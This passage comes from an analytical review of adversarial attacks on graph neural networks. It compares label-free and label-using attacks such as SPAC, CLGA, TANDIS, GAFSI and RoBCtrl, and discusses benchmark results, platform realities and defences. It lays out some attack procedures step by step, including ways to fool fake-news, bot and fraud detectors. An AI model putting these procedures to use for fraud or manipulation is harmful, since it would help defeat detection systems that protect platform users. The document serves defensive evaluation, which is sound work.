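On Cora, SPAC raised the error rate by 1.5 points more than DICE in both evasion and poisoning, a difference of 15 of the 1,000 test nodes. SPAC was weaker than the strongest attacks, and the gap was much larger in poisoning. In evasion, SPAC raised the error rate by 3.6 points and PGD-CE by 5.3, so SPAC did about two thirds as much damage. In poisoning, SPAC raised it by 3.8 points and Meta-Self by 24.3, so SPAC did less than a sixth as much.

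Results on the other networks make it even harder to give a single figure. SPAC did only about a third of PGD-CE's damage on Citeseer but twice as much on PolBlogs, even though PGD-CE had access to the victim model's internals. In poisoning on Blogcatalog, a social network with 5,196 nodes, SPAC reached 47.8% and Meta-Train only 36.0%. This may be because Meta-Train targets the model's fit on its training nodes, of which there were only 120, while SPAC disturbs the whole graph, but Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Meta-Self, which measures damage on the unlabelled nodes, still beat SPAC on Blogcatalog by 11 points.

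The gap between DICE and random flips is interesting too, because neither attack uses a model. DICE is roughly what a random attacker would do if it knew the classes. In poisoning, that knowledge was worth 1.8 points on Cora and 12 points on PolBlogs. PolBlogs has two classes, so something like half of all random pairs already share a class and an attacker without labels wastes many of its additions. On Cora, with its seven topics, far fewer are wasted. (The comparison isn't exact. Random flips almost always add an edge, because most pairs have none, whereas DICE also removes some.)

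### CLGA on classification and on link prediction

Zhang and colleagues measured the damage to contrastive embeddings on two tasks, node classification and the prediction of missing links. They score link prediction by AUC, the chance that the model rates a real link above a pair with no link, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results with 10% of the edges changed. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

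| Attack | Needs true labels | Cora, accuracy | CiteSeer, accuracy | PolBlogs, accuracy | Cora, link AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | yes | 61.7% | 29.5% | 80.1% | 0.850 |
| MinMax | yes | 61.7% | 56.2% | 79.9% | 0.894 |
| PGD | yes | 74.0% | 60.6% | 79.9% | 0.907 |
| DICE | yes | 72.4% | 52.5% | 73.9% | 0.859 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | no | 76.7% | 66.1% | 78.9% | 0.910 |
| CLGA | no | 68.1% | 53.7% | 77.3% | 0.842 |

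(PGD and MinMax are gradient attacks that use a GCN surrogate. MinMax also retrains its surrogate as it goes.)

The abstract describes CLGA's performance as "comparable" with that of supervised attacks, which use labels. That description is fair, judging by how often CLGA did more damage in classification tests. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four supervised attacks on three networks, using three budgets for each network, and CLGA did more damage in 20 of the 36 comparisons.

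But an attacker with labels would choose the strongest attack available. Compared with the strongest of the four supervised attacks in each test, CLGA won only once, on Cora with 1% of the edges changed, and it lost by 24 points on CiteSeer with 10% changed. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues write that CLGA is comparable with "some of" the supervised attacks, which fits their results better.

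Many of the 36 comparisons were also very close, and the measurements are noisy, so differences of a percentage point or two probably mean little. On CiteSeer, for example, Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack left the classifier more accurate after changing 10% of the edges (66.1%) than after changing 1% (64.4%).

When the victim was an ordinary GCN on Cora, the gap depended on the budget:

| Edges changed | Accuracy after Metattack | Accuracy after CLGA |
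|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| 5% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 76.9% |

Metattack and CLGA reduced the GCN's accuracy about equally when they changed about 50 edges, but Metattack did far more damage with about 530. Zhang and colleagues don't report the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph, so we can only estimate CLGA's damage as a share of Metattack's. The weakest attack at the smallest budget left the GCN at 82.4%. If the clean accuracy was close to that, Metattack lowered it by about 19 points at the largest budget and CLGA by between 5 and 6, somewhat under a third as much.

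So labels might hardly matter to an attacker who can make only a few changes. I would be cautious about this conclusion, since on CiteSeer, with the contrastive victim, Metattack already led by 4.5 points at the 1% budget.

On link prediction, Metattack's advantage almost disappears. On Cora, AUC under Metattack and CLGA differed by at most 0.001 at the two smaller budgets, and at the largest CLGA reduced it slightly more, to 0.842 against Metattack's 0.850. On CiteSeer, Metattack reduced AUC more at every budget, but never by more than 0.007. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that Metattack uses labels and gradients to find the edges that matter for node classification, which may not be the edges that matter for another task.

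So labels may help most on the task they describe. The results fit that reading without settling it. DICE has nothing but labels to go on, and it came third on Cora's link prediction and did the most harm of all six attacks on PolBlogs at the two larger budgets. Linking nodes of different classes also teaches a model false lessons about who links to whom, so class labels carry over to link prediction to some extent. (MinMax's three link-prediction scores for PolBlogs repeat its CiteSeer scores digit for digit, presumably a copying slip.)

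### What the stronger attackers know besides labels

The gap between SPAC and Meta-Self doesn't show how much strength an attack loses without labels, because the two attackers also differ in several other ways.

PGD-CE uses the victim model's gradients, and its published formula also uses the true labels of the test nodes. If PGD-CE beats SPAC, either the gradients or the labels could be the reason.

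Metattack is also given the victim's training nodes, which may help it more than the classes do. When Zhan and Pei trained a GCN on different nodes from the ones Metattack used, the GCN's error rate on Cora was only 19.5%, even with 20% of the edges changed. At the same budget, Metattack with pseudo-labels produced an error rate of 22.6% against victims with freshly drawn training sets. An attacker with true classes and the wrong training set therefore did no better than one with guessed classes. This doesn't show that the classes are worthless, because the two tests had different rules, and an attacker who knew the classes but not the training set would have reason to spread its changes more widely.

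An attack's relative strength also depends on how closely its surrogate matches the victim. CLGA trains a contrastive model as its surrogate, while Metattack trains a simplified GCN. On Cora at the largest budget, Metattack led CLGA by 13.6 points when the victim was a GCN, but by 6.5 when the victim was contrastive.

Lin and colleagues also tested their poisoned GCNs on the clean graph. This test favours Metattack, which works mainly by corrupting the learned weights. It doesn't measure the harm from surrounding test nodes with the wrong neighbours, so it understates attacks that work mostly that way.

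The same attack can give very different results in different experiments. When Metattack changed 5% of Cora's edges, a GCN's error rate was 23.1% in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, 27.0% in Zhang and colleagues' and 42.7% in Lin and colleagues'. That spread of about 20 points is larger than most of the gaps between attacks with and without labels, so comparing SPAC's figure from one paper with Metattack's from another would not show which attack is stronger.

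### Changing only the labels

A clean test would use one attack and vary only the share p of nodes whose true class the attacker knows:

1. Fix the graph, the victim, its training set and the budget.
2. Draw the attacker's labelled nodes independently of the victim's training set. Otherwise a larger p also tells the attacker more about who is in that set.
3. Fill in the missing classes with a surrogate's predictions. At p = 0 there is nothing to train a surrogate on, so use clusters.
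4. Run the attack, retrain the victim if the attack is poisoning, and record the error rate E(p).
5. Repeat with new random draws, for values of p from 0 to 1.

With $E_{rand}$ for the error rate after random changes of the same number, the share of its strength that the attack keeps is

$$\frac{E(p) - E_{rand}}{E(1) - E_{rand}}$$

Three studies have run parts of this test, and all three found that extra labels add little.

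*Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hussain, Cao and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the full design. Its attacker tries to make the model treat two groups of people unequally, and measures success by how much more often the model gives one group the favourable prediction. The most effective method adds links between people who differ in both class and group. In a network of basketball players, for example, it links highly paid foreign players to poorly paid Americans, which makes the model more likely to predict high salaries for Americans. The attacker knows everyone's group but only some people's class, and uses a surrogate GCN to predict the rest.

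Hussain and colleagues varied the share of nodes whose classes the attacker knew from 10% to 50%. They kept the victim's training data fixed and added links equal to 15% of the existing ones. They tested two samples of Pokec, a Slovak social network, and a co-authorship network of computer scientists. The attacks already caused large unfairness at 10%. Knowing more labels did not obviously increase it, except slightly on Pokec with the most effective method.

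This is good evidence for the range it covers, but 10% of the 20,111 computer scientists is still about 2,000 labels. A surrogate can learn a two-class problem from far fewer, so if the attack weakens sharply at some point, that point is probably below 10%. The attack also barely changed the model's accuracy, and an attack aimed at accuracy might depend on labels differently.

Zügner and Günnemann compared Meta-Self, which is given the true classes of 10% of the nodes and uses predicted classes for the rest, with a version that is given all the true classes. They attacked the GCN, a column network (another model that combines neighbours' data) and DeepWalk on each of three graphs. The version with all the true classes did more damage than Meta-Self in five of the nine cases and less in four. It fell furthest behind against DeepWalk on PolBlogs, where the error rate was 52.3%, compared with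 59.0% for Meta-Self.

The remaining study, *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019), concerns older methods that spread known labels through a graph without a neural network. Its attacker corrupts training labels instead of edges. On two classification datasets, an attacker who estimated the unlabelled nodes' classes chose exactly the same labels to flip as one who knew them, in all but one setting. On two regression datasets, using estimates made the attack only slightly weaker. The attacker has the training labels throughout, and only the other nodes' labels are hidden, so the paper goes too far in concluding that hiding the true labels cannot protect such models.

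These results suggest that once an attacker has a reasonable sample of true labels, getting the rest barely strengthens the attack. None of the three studies tests an attacker who starts with no labels, as an outsider attacking a social platform would.

### A benchmark with 453,000 training runs

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues shows how much test conditions can change such results. It took 453,461 training runs, most of them to tune the models. The researchers compared six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own on six networks, against ordinary and defended victims. For each run they chose 50 targets that the victim classified correctly: 10 each with the most links, the fewest links, the widest margins and the narrowest margins, plus 10 at random.

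The usual practice, which goes back to Nettack, leaves out the two groups of targets chosen by number of links. Including them lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 15 on PubMed. Well-connected nodes are hard to attack because one new neighbour among many changes little. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks caused 88% of targets with a single link to be misclassified, but only 31% of those with ten links and 6% of those with fourteen.

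Tuning the victim model also changed success rates, by 5.2 points on average compared with fixed settings and by more than 15 in some cases. Some rates rose and others fell. The clearest drop was for the baseline against two of the models, GIN and GraphSAGE, where tuning cut its success by about 9 points and moved it down almost three places in a ranking of seven. Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used victims with fixed settings, so tuning might change the order of some attacks in their tables.

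For each change, the baseline, L¹D-RND, decides by coin toss whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that aren't linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and cuts off the one with the highest "influence", the sum of the absolute feature values of that neighbour and the nodes around it. The published algorithm takes the target, the graph, the features, a budget and a sampling rate. It uses no classes of any kind, so it is label-free, although Ngo and colleagues present it only as a naive attack.

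The next table shows the share of targets misclassified after an evasion attack changes a single edge. The GNNGuard defence reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes or removes those edges.

| Network | GCN, baseline | GCN, best published attack | GNNGuard, baseline | GNNGuard, best published attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| CiteSeer | 15.2% | 34.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
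| PubMed | 10.9% | 35.9% | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Against an undefended GCN, the baseline's success rate was 30% to 44% of the best attack's. Against GNNGuard, it did about as well as attacks that train on labels, with differences smaller than the variation between runs. On Cora, GNNGuard cut the success rate of the best attack, PR-BCD, from 32.1% to 8.1%. Across three networks, three defended models and five budgets, the baseline had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests.

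The baseline's preference for well-connected nodes may explain why it is weak against a GCN. Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) show in *Structack* that in a simplified GCN, a node's influence on its neighbour shrinks with the square root of each one's number of links. Unlike the baseline, their label-free attack picks the nodes with the fewest links, or the least central ones by some other measure, and pairs them so that the partners are as far apart in the graph as possible. It doesn't use node features either, and they report that it approaches Metattack's performance.

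Ngo and colleagues did not test GF-Attack, SPAC, CLGA or TANDIS. All six published attacks in the benchmark are grey-box, meaning the attacker has the training data and labels, so their ranking can't be applied to label-free attacks. Well-connected nodes probably resist label-free attacks too, because their resistance comes from how the victim model averages over neighbours and not from how the attacker picked the edge.

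GNNGuard's success is less certain to carry over. It rates a link by how similar the two nodes are, so it should catch many harmful links whichever attack chose them. But in Sharma and colleagues' tests, a single edge chosen by TANDIS lowered GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora by 12.6% of its original value. That is more than the 8.4% of targets on which the best label-using attack succeeded in the benchmark. However, the two studies chose their targets differently, and only Ngo and colleagues deliberately included the best-connected nodes.

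## What label-free attacks change for platforms and defenders

In most of these tests, the attacker sees the whole graph and can change any link at the target. On a real platform, an attacker without labels still needs a view of the graph, the nodes' features, accounts that can make or cut links, and some way to tell whether the attack worked. The attacker must also make few enough changes to escape notice.

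### What the attacker still needs

Features are the easiest of these for an attacker to do without, since SPAC and Structack don't use them. Attacks vary more in how much of the graph they need. GF-Attack starts from the eigenvalues of the whole graph, while the simple baseline in the 2026 benchmark can add a link using only the number of links each account in a sample has.

Simple attacks also run on larger graphs. Ngo and colleagues tested seven attacks on a citation network of 169,343 papers, which is still small by industry standards. Only the label-free baseline and two attacks that use labels finished within 120 hours. With one changed link per target, the baseline made a GCN misclassify 16% of the targets, and the better of the two label-based attacks reached 37%.

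Access to accounts is a bigger problem for attackers. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that real adversaries may not be able to change arbitrary edges. Sharma and colleagues do restrict their attacker to accessible accounts, but even a stranger with a public profile has to accept a friend request before a link exists. Sharma and colleagues argue that sending these requests from bots is easier than gaining access to Facebook's training model. That is surely true, though Facebook has a rule that flags accounts that send requests too quickly.

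A few new links at one account will probably go unnoticed. Attacks on the whole graph are harder to hide, since altering 5% of the follow links in TwiBot-22, a small sample of Twitter, would take about 185,000 changes. Well-connected targets, which were hard to attack in the benchmark, also require more changes.

Then the attacker has to find out whether any of it worked. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) call some machine-learning systems "invisible" because attackers get no usable feedback and may not even know that the system uses a model.

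The hardest requirement for an attacker to meet depends on the platform. On Bitcoin, it is finding out whether an attack worked, because each test requires a real payment. On Facebook, a failed attack does eventually lead to a suspension, so the hardest requirement is probably knowing the graph, because outsiders can't see which accounts share a device.

### Whether labels were ever the obstacle

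Chang and colleagues consider it almost impossible for an attacker who depends on labels or predictions to threaten a real system. Bitcoin fits their argument because its graph is public and its labels are scarce. Sharma and colleagues add that a platform may use one graph for several tasks that outsiders know nothing about. A label-dependent attacker would need new labels for each task, but TANDIS trains once per network, whatever the task. They conclude that hiding the model or the task is not enough protection.

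Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta and at Norton's research group, doubt that real attackers work like this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for incidents involving adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) and found none. They also looked at about 9,000 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a few of the others more closely and found tricks that people have used for decades.

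In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Their account of Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, is the most relevant part for graphs. The first layers block attacks at scale, often without machine learning, and deep learning matters mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict depends on several layers and comes with a delay. An attacker who could fool a GNN in the last layer would still have to get past the other three.

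This is good evidence that low-effort tactics work. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses anything else, and Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they "cannot prove it (yet)". A graph attack that used a few ordinary friend requests would leave little trace, so it would be unlikely to appear in a database of reported incidents.

Later papers have taken both sides. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, agrees that the practical attacks are simple, blind changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a white-box threat model already includes weaker attackers, because anyone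 who can compute gradients can also attack without them.

That is true of attackers but not of individual attacks. A simple rule can find changes that a gradient method misses, as the benchmark's baseline did against defended models. Testing a system only with a sophisticated white-box attack therefore doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a simple one.

Whether an attack needs gradients is also partly separate from whether it needs labels. Structack's rule (link poorly connected accounts that are far apart) needs neither, and a patient fraudster could follow it by hand. Dropping the labels thus brings some published attacks closer to the low-effort tactics that Apruzzese and colleagues describe. Labels were a major obstacle in the Bitcoin case, but in the Facebook case they were one of several and probably not the largest.

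### An attack on fake-news detectors

Some fake-news detectors judge a story partly by who shared it and how it spread. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents GAFSI, an attack that adds fake shares. The attacker controls some accounts and can see the users, posts and shares, but doesn't know the detector or how it turns the shares into a graph. Some detectors link users to stories, some link stories that the same people shared, and others build a tree of reposts for each story. GAFSI adds the fake shares to the raw data, so they end up in whichever graph the detector builds.

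The attacker does have labels, however. The surrogates train on the same labelled stories as the detectors, 20% of the total plus 10% for tuning, and the target's true class sets the direction of the attack:

1. Train a surrogate on the repost trees. Use its gradients to find which user features push the target towards the wrong class, and keep the controlled accounts that score highest on them.
2. Train a second surrogate on the graph of users and stories. From the remaining accounts, pick the one whose link to the target has the largest gradient, add the link, and repeat until the budget runs out.
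3. Give each chosen account one new post, and use the gradients again to decide whether it should share the story directly or share someone's repost.
4. Fill the new post with text copied from an existing one, chosen to push the target further towards the wrong class.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight detectors on two datasets, Politifact and Gossipcop. The table gives the share of fake stories that each detector took for real ones:

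| Detector's graph | Model | Politifact, before | Politifact, after | Gossipcop, before | Gossipcop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and stories | GCN | 20% | 100% | 2% | 57% |
| Users and stories | GraphSAGE | 27% | 85% | 10% | 92% |
| Users and stories | GAT | 21% | 70% | 4% | 23% |
| Stories with shared users | DECOR-GCN | 18% | 92% | 7% | 78% |
| Repost tree | UPFD-GCN | 26% | 98% | 2% | 85% |
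| Repost tree | UPFD-GraphSAGE | 26% | 96% | 2% | 68% |
| Repost tree | UPFD-GAT | 27% | 48% | 2% | 75% |
| Two-way repost tree | BiGCN | 21% | 91% | 4% | 63% |

In the reverse attack, which makes real stories look fake, the error rates ended up between 24% and 100%.

These effects are large, but the attacker also has a large budget and may add as many shares as the story originally had. Using the full budget on a story that 80 people shared takes 80 controlled accounts. Stories with more sharers were also harder to flip.

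Adding the same number of random shares raised the error rate by at most 14 percentage points, and usually by far less. Most of the damage therefore comes from how the attack chooses shares, which it does using surrogate models trained on labels. Against BiGCN, which reads the posts' text, the choice of text made most of the difference. In a separate test on Politifact, the error rate was 12% before the attack, 14% with empty posts, 20% with randomly copied text and 91% with text chosen using the surrogate. The choice of what to share mattered less. Against UPFD-GCN, the error rate was 79% when every account shared the story directly, compared with 84% for the full method.

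Zhu and colleagues didn't test guessed labels, so we don't know how much weaker their attack is when the attacker has no labels. This may not matter much for fake news, one of the few applications where it is fair to assume the attacker has some. The fact-checking site PolitiFact publishes its verdicts, and people who spread a false story often know that it is false.

### Bots and fraud gangs

The same assumption is harder to defend for social bots. *RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attack in which the attacker can change only the links of the bots it controls (200 in the experiments), but sees everyone's posts, profile data and friendships, and "the labels of some users". The attack uses the reward from RL-S2V, with a surrogate GCN in place of the victim.

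The results depended heavily on the network. On Cresci-15, which has 5,301 accounts and 14,220 links, adding 15% more links lowered the accuracy of six detectors by 29 to 49 percentage points. On MGTAB, which has 10,199 accounts and 1.7 million links, no detector lost more than 7 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MGTAB's much greater density. The attack could also add only 0.35% more links on MGTAB, although that is about 6,000, nearly three times as many as it added to Cresci-15. Real social networks are probably more like MGTAB in this respect.

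In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulate spam-review, fake-news and medical-insurance gangs that add fake accounts to protect several members at once. Their attack, MonTi, outperformed earlier injection attacks on five real networks. They too call the setting black-box and give the attacker some of the labels.

*Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports a small experiment that comes closest to a label-free test. Bots on a shopping site added visits to popular pages or skipped unpopular ones. To do this, an attacker needs no knowledge of the detector and no labels beyond knowing which sessions are their own. GraphSAGE held up fairly well against one to three such edits per session, while a model that ignored the graph got worse quickly. This suggests that GraphSAGE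 can tolerate some blind edits, but it is little evidence of how it would handle an attack like TANDIS, which picks its links more carefully.

### What hidden labels still protect

Secrecy may still be useful as a defence, despite its poor reputation. Apruzzese and colleagues see value even in measures that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common.

Hiding node labels keeps attackers from learning the names of the classes. A fraudster wants the model to classify him as "normal", but a label-free attack aims only to disrupt the model's predictions. Without labels, he also can't tell which accounts would help him if he befriended them.

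Hiding labels also hides which nodes the victim trained on, and Metattack lost most of its effect when the victim trained on different nodes from those the attack assumed. This protection helps mainly against poisoning, and a platform loses it by publishing even a small labelled sample of its training data.

Attackers can also use verdicts to learn which accounts got through. Suppose an attack works on one account in five, and a fraudster applies it to 100 accounts. About 20 will get through, but he doesn't know which. If the platform reveals its verdicts at once, he can move all his business to those 20 and study what they have in common. If it delays them, he has to risk money on all 100, but abusive accounts also stay active in the meantime.

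### Defences that don't rely on secrecy

Other defences should work even if the attacker knows every label. The best known of these ignores or weakens links between dissimilar nodes, as GNNGuard does. *RABot* (2026), a social bot detector, learns by trial and error which links to filter out.

Filtering assumes that honest links join similar nodes. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages with low homophily, GNNGuard removed every link. No attack on links could then succeed, but the model also had no links left to use. Filtering may also remove evidence that a fraud detector needs, because, as Choi and colleagues point out, fraudsters deliberately connect to honest users, and those links join dissimilar accounts. RUNG, a different defence, did better on the two low-homophily networks in the benchmark. With one changed link, no evasion attack exceeded 3%, although poisoning still reached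 21%.

A defence against poisoning, such as GNNGuard, may fail against evasion. When Sharma and colleagues attacked link prediction, GNNGuard lost more accuracy than the ordinary models did.

They also looked for signs that would give TANDIS away. On Cora, they ranked the nodes that an attacker could connect to or disconnect from a target by how much each change would distort the target's neighbourhood, and compared this with rankings by simple properties:

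| Property of the node at the other end | Rank correlation with distortion |
|---|---|
| Local clustering coefficient | +0.25 |
| Similarity of its features to the target's | −0.20 |
| Number of links | −0.15 |

A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. In the six-node graph it is 1 for node 1, whose two neighbours are linked, and 1/3 for node 3. Harmful links tend to lead to unfamiliar nodes in tight groups. Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that such a node brings many others close to the target. This fits poorly with the third row, because a node with few links brings few others. Perhaps members of a tight group have similar embeddings, so joining the group pulls the target's embedding strongly in one direction.

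All three correlations are statistically significant but weak. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in rank. The correlation for features also has a spread of ±0.196, almost as large as the correlation itself. A filter built on these signs would raise many false alarms. Suppose one new link in 10,000 is malicious, and a rule flags half of the malicious links and 5% of the honest ones. Only about one in 1,000 flagged links would then be malicious. This may be why Sharma and colleagues conclude that the changes "may be hard to detect".

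One possible defence is to look for the distortion in an account's neighbourhood and deactivate the links that cause it. A platform can compute the Jaccard distance between an account's neighbours last week and this week as easily as an attacker can. But for an account with d neighbours, one new link gives a distance of 1/(d + 1), which is 0.5 for an account with one friend and about 0.01 for an account with a hundred. A fixed threshold would flag nearly every new user and miss most changes to established ones. Comparing accounts with others of similar age and size makes more sense. Even then, a change of school or job could look like an attack, and an attacker can spread the links over months to make them harder to detect.

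Statistics for the whole network can help against larger attacks. RoBCtrl's extra links on Cresci-15 enlarged the biggest connected group from 1,275 accounts to 1,778, a change that would be hard for a platform to miss. For payment networks, *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting short cycles, in which money returns to its sender after two or three payments. It also shows how an attacker might respond by adding a penalty to the attack for every change in these counts. Monitoring the counts therefore limits an informed attacker's choices but doesn't rule out an attack.

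Another option is adversarial training, which trains the model on graphs that an attack has altered. Heijmans and colleagues found that it consistently made money-laundering detectors more robust to their attacks. As a worst case, they gave the attacker the model and all the labels. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also reports substantial gains, though none of the hardened detectors was perfect. A platform has the labels it needs for such training, and it would be sensible to include easy-to-make label-free changes among the attacks.

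### What a robustness test should state

Apruzzese and colleagues found that machine-learning security researchers use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, and ask them to define the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy precisely. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that researchers judge attacks less strictly than defences and that supposedly realistic attacks often assume privileged access. For attacks on graphs, Ngo and colleagues ask for tuned victim models, repeated random splits, varied targets, and tests with and without defences. Their criteria don't cover label access, which was the same for all the published attacks they compared.

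A few plain entries would fill that gap. Here they are for three attacks:

| What to state | GAFSI | RoBCtrl | TANDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels the attacker learns from | 20% of stories, plus 10% for tuning | "Some users" | None |
| Are they the victim's own training labels? | Yes | Not specified in the threat model | No labels |
| Class of the target | True | True | Not used |
| Answers from the victim | None | None | None |
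| Links the attacker can change | New shares by controlled accounts | New links from controlled bots | The target's links to accessible accounts |

If the attacker does get answers, researchers should also report how many, in what form (a class, a score or a suspension) and after what delay. They should state whether they used true labels to choose the targets, and how many targets the victim misclassified before the attack. GAFSI's success rates, for instance, include stories that the detector had already misclassified.

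Researchers testing a label-dependent attack should also run it with clusters in place of the true labels, and run a baseline that makes the same number of random changes. This would take little extra work on most of the standard datasets, and the results would show a platform how much of the danger remains if its labels stay secret.
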